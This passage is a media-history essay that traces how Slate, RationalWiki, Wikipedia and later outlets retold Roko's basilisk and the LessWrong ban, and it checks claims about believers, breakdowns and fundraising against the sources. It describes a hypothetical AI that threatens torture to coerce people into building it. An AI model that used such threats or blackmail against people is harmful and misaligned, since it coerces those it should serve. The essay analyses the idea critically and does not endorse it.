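Journalists had noticed the story by July 2012, when Nitasha Tiku repeated a rumour that the thread had disappeared after a reader had a nervous breakdown. Her article was about New York's futurists and appeared in Betabeat, the *New York Observer*'s technology site. According to RationalWiki, the name "Roko's basilisk" began trending on Google late that year. In *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), a June discussion on the community site MetaFilter, one commenter accused LessWrong's members of religiously worshipping "a bizarre set of leaders". People were therefore already mocking the episode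 a month before the publication of the article that most later writers rely on.

### What Slate added

*Slate* published David Auerbach's *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time* on 17 July 2014. Auerbach quoted Yudkowsky's reply to Roko and Roko's later regret but did not credit RationalWiki, and the editor who had started its article complained about the omission.

Auerbach explained the argument through Newcomb's paradox. A predictor that has always been right offers you two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only Box B, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, yet people who take only Box B end up richer. Timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends taking only Box B. In Auerbach's version, the basilisk wants you to take both boxes, which means devoting your life to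 creating it, and Box B contains eternal torment if you refuse.

Auerbach's simplest reason for obeying the predictor is that you might be living inside its simulation. RationalWiki's editors credit that argument to a February 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong and note that Roko did not use it. Auerbach also described the AI as "somewhat malevolent", and in his opening paragraph as simply evil. Roko's AI was benevolent, and his objection to SIAI's plans depended on that.

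Auerbach's extract from Yudkowsky's reply is also misleading. It keeps the capital letters and the insults but omits the advice to ignore blackmail and the doubt that anybody knew enough to be at risk, which makes Yudkowsky sound surer of the danger than he was. But Auerbach was fair about the reason for the ban, writing that Yudkowsky censored the topic because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected the basilisk to exist.

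Other outlets turned the argument into advice. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger's October 2015 post, quotes *Business Insider*'s moral, "You better help the robots make the world a better place", and a similar line from the website Outer Places. Dylan Love of *Business Insider* called the AI only "seemingly evil", which is closer to Roko's description than Auerbach's was.

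The audience grew again in 2018. A character in the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* decided to work on an AI for fear of what it might do to people who hadn't helped. Then the press reported that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had got together over a pun on "rococo" and "Roko". Grimes had used the pun in a 2015 video, which has a character called Roccoco Basilisk. The Conversation's article on the couple again calls the thought experiment "terrifying" and explains it through Newcomb's paradox. The press was covering the couple's relationship, which has no bearing on what LessWrong's users thought in 2010.

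### Did LessWrong's users believe it?

Auerbach wrote that "some very influential and wealthy scientists and techies believe it", without naming any, and that "at least some" LessWrong members accepted the necessary premises. He did not quite say that belief was general, but his article's subtitle went further by asking why techno-futurists were so "freaked out". Bensinger quoted that phrase when criticizing him, though an editor may well have written it.

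Bensinger worked for MIRI, as SIAI was by then called, so he had an interest in clearing its name. He pointed out that anyone with a few karma points (the site's voting score) could post on LessWrong without anybody's endorsement, and that other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument. He also complained that Auerbach had not addressed how many users believed it.

The surviving replies and the 2016 survey mostly support Bensinger. When LessWrong users discussed the *Slate* article, one guessed that fewer than ten people believed in the basilisk, but thought that more avoided the subject just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. If so, the ban produced some of the caution that outsiders took for belief.

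A critic commenting on Bensinger's post made the narrower charge that hardly anyone accepted the argument as Roko wrote it, but many users thought something like it was plausible. A defender compared Yudkowsky's caution to the way German nuclear power stations train desk workers to avoid paper cuts. The critic replied that code becomes safer when many experts examine it, not when its author keeps it secret. The narrower charge fits Yudkowsky, who admitted that he was worried about variants, but there is much less evidence that it fits the other users.

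RationalWiki, a volunteer-edited site that debunks what its editors see as pseudoscience and crankery, later moved away from the claim that "they really do believe that". By 2021 its article said that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocated the basilisk as true, although both advocated "almost all of the premises". *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post by another critic, called it "basically a meme used to mock LW" and said it was unclear how seriously anyone had taken it.

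### Pascal's wager and the donations

In 2015 RationalWiki introduced the basilisk as "a futurist version of Pascal's wager". The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers even if they doubt that God exists, because an infinite reward or punishment outweighs any finite loss. RationalWiki described the basilisk as an argument "used" to persuade people to accept certain ideas about AI, or even to donate money.

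Bensinger replied that nobody had ever cited a case of someone using the basilisk that way. He thought the confusion was partly about logic. "If we build this AI, it will punish people who gave too little" is a conditional statement, and somebody who accepts it can either give more money or refuse to build the AI. Roko wanted SIAI to change the AI's design. RationalWiki's editors later dropped the word "used" and wrote that the basilisk "resembles" such a wager.

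Bensinger overstated his case when he wrote that "the opposite is true". Roko's lottery scheme also offered donors a way to satisfy the AI. Roko made his clearest objection to SIAI's design in the comments, which Yudkowsky deleted along with the post, so a later reader could easily miss it.

The comparison with Pascal also has some basis in the original thread. One commenter thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI. The reply, which RationalWiki's editors seem to attribute to Roko, was that 10<sup>50</sup> lives were at stake. Multiplying that by one in a billion still leaves 10<sup>41</sup> lives, so hardly any realistic estimate of the probability would be low enough to defeat the argument, which is the feature of Pascal's reasoning that people most distrust.

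SIAI's real fundraising made the misreading easier. RationalWiki cites a talk in which the organisation claimed to save eight lives per dollar donated, a figure that Anna Salamon, who had worked there, treated much more cautiously in 2014. One donor wrote that SIAI had advised him to give it all his charitable donations. These appeals were extravagant, but they didn't threaten anyone with punishment. A commenter under Bensinger's post came closest to using the argument positively, supporting a "mild" version in which the AI punishes nobody and rewards people who helped, perhaps with a doubled basic income. The charge that anyone used the basilisk to raise money is therefore unsupported.

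The anthropologist Beth Singler took up the religious comparison in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, published in the journal *Implicit Religion* in 2017. Scholars use "implicit religion" to mean secular commitments that work in people's lives much as religion does. Singler's reference list includes a copy of Roko's post, RationalWiki, *Slate*, LessWrong's own wiki and Yudkowsky's comments on Reddit, so she drew on both sides of the dispute. She writes that the thought experiment caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, which is milder than *Slate*'s version and better supported. Her approach also allows a comparison with religion without assuming that users accepted Roko's conclusion.

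Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* is a similar but looser exercise. Its writer calls the idea "Digital Calvinism" and compares it to Jonathan Edwards's sermon on hell, in which God's punishments seem cruel only because people see so little. The resemblance is real, but the writer relies on Love's account in *Business Insider* for the AI's motives.

### The sentence about breakdowns

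Auerbach wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". Yudkowsky's surviving comments from July 2010 mention harm to readers and one colleague's nightmares, but no breakdown. The breakdown claim had already appeared in Betabeat's rumour. Auerbach, or whoever he relied on, may have combined that rumour with Yudkowsky's comments about harm and nightmares.

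In October 2021 a LessWrong user published a private message from the person he believed to be that colleague. The sender recalled being anxious at times about acausal blackmail and simulations, though not about the basilisk in particular, and denied having anything like a nervous breakdown. By then Wikipedia's article on LessWrong stated that Yudkowsky had banned the topic because it gave some readers nervous breakdowns.

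| Date | Source | People affected | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Roko | One person at SIAI | "Terrible nightmares" |
| July 2010 | Yudkowsky | "At least some readers" | "Actual psychological damage" |
| July 2012 | Betabeat, reporting a rumour | One reader | A nervous breakdown |
| July 2014 | *Slate* | Several users | Nightmares, and nearly a breakdown |
| By October 2021 | Wikipedia | Some readers | Nervous breakdowns |

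Grunge's *Roko's Basilisk* shows how such claims spread. It cites *Slate* for the users' distress, then quotes Roko's regret, ending the quotation at the same word as Auerbach did. Auerbach had presented the quotation as Roko blaming LessWrong, but Roko's regret was broader.

### How far the press made the myth

Bensinger called this process "citogenesis", meaning that writers repeat one another until a claim looks well sourced. He added that the ban had given LessWrong's users little chance to correct anyone. Although he was defending MIRI, he also put "a big part of the blame" on the site's own moderation.

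The order of events supports him on that. The ban came first, RationalWiki's editor declared a few months later that LessWrong's users believed in the idea, and the press covered the story after that. *Slate* added the evil AI, the "most terrifying" label and Yudkowsky's supposed statement about breakdowns, and brought the story to many more people. The belief was already circulating before any of the articles discussed here.

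The early critics also had reasons for what they wrote, since the ban was real, Yudkowsky's reply was alarming, and outsiders had little else to go on. Auerbach's larger worry, about people who think they have "transcended conventional morality", did not depend on the basilisk. He correctly cited Yudkowsky as arguing that torturing one person for 50 years is better than putting dust specks in a sufficiently vast number of eyes.

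LessWrong users understood that the ban had publicized the basilisk. One blamed Yudkowsky's reaction and cited the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Another, commenting on Bensinger's post, objected that successful censorship goes unnoticed, so nobody knows how often censorship fails. He said a bot had removed every post about Tesla from a technology forum on Reddit for over a year before anyone noticed. This suggests that Yudkowsky's mistake was censoring so conspicuously. A newcomer suspected that Yudkowsky had wanted the traffic, but Bensinger thought anger and haste were enough to explain his reaction.

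### Retellings of 2025 and 2026

The ban is a much weaker excuse for recent writers' mistakes, because they can read copies of the post and Bensinger's corrections. Several returned to the story after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of AI. A New Statesman (2025) writer who thinks Yudkowsky is not "a serious person" brought up the basilisk and the joke that Musk and Grimes shared. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, the reviewer says LessWrong is known for "fomenting fringe concepts" such as the basilisk. That description is odd, because the site banned the topic for about five years. An IFLScience writer wrongly calls the topic "briefly banned".

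Wikipedia's article on the basilisk, as it stood in March 2026, balances *Slate*'s label with the LessWrong user Gwern's remark that few users took the idea very seriously. But it also has Auerbach saying that the singularity and the basilisk bring about "the equivalent of God itself". Auerbach wrote "the machine equivalent of God", referring only to the singularity and describing what LessWrong's members thought. In September, Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) introduced the basilisk as "popular among a certain set", including "hyper-rationalists" and effective altruists. That is true if "popular" means that they have heard of it, but a reader could easily take it to mean that they believe it.

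Carl Brown's piece, which West Coast Stat Views reproduced in July 2026, uses Chivers's book in a similar way. Brown quotes Chivers's description of the AI's threat and then calls it "this belief", one "even more unhinged than it sounds". In the quoted passage, Chivers sets out an argument without saying that anyone accepts it. Brown concedes that some people who fear AI say they reject every version, and his main point is that the story shows how much power rationalists expect an AI to have. The quotation supports that point, since an AI that can copy a dead person's mind would be very powerful.

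Brown links to copies of the original post and discussion, but his only evidence of the users' distress is Auerbach's sentence in *Slate* about breakdowns. The blogger who reproduced Brown's piece then asks what "actually terrorized all these True Believers".
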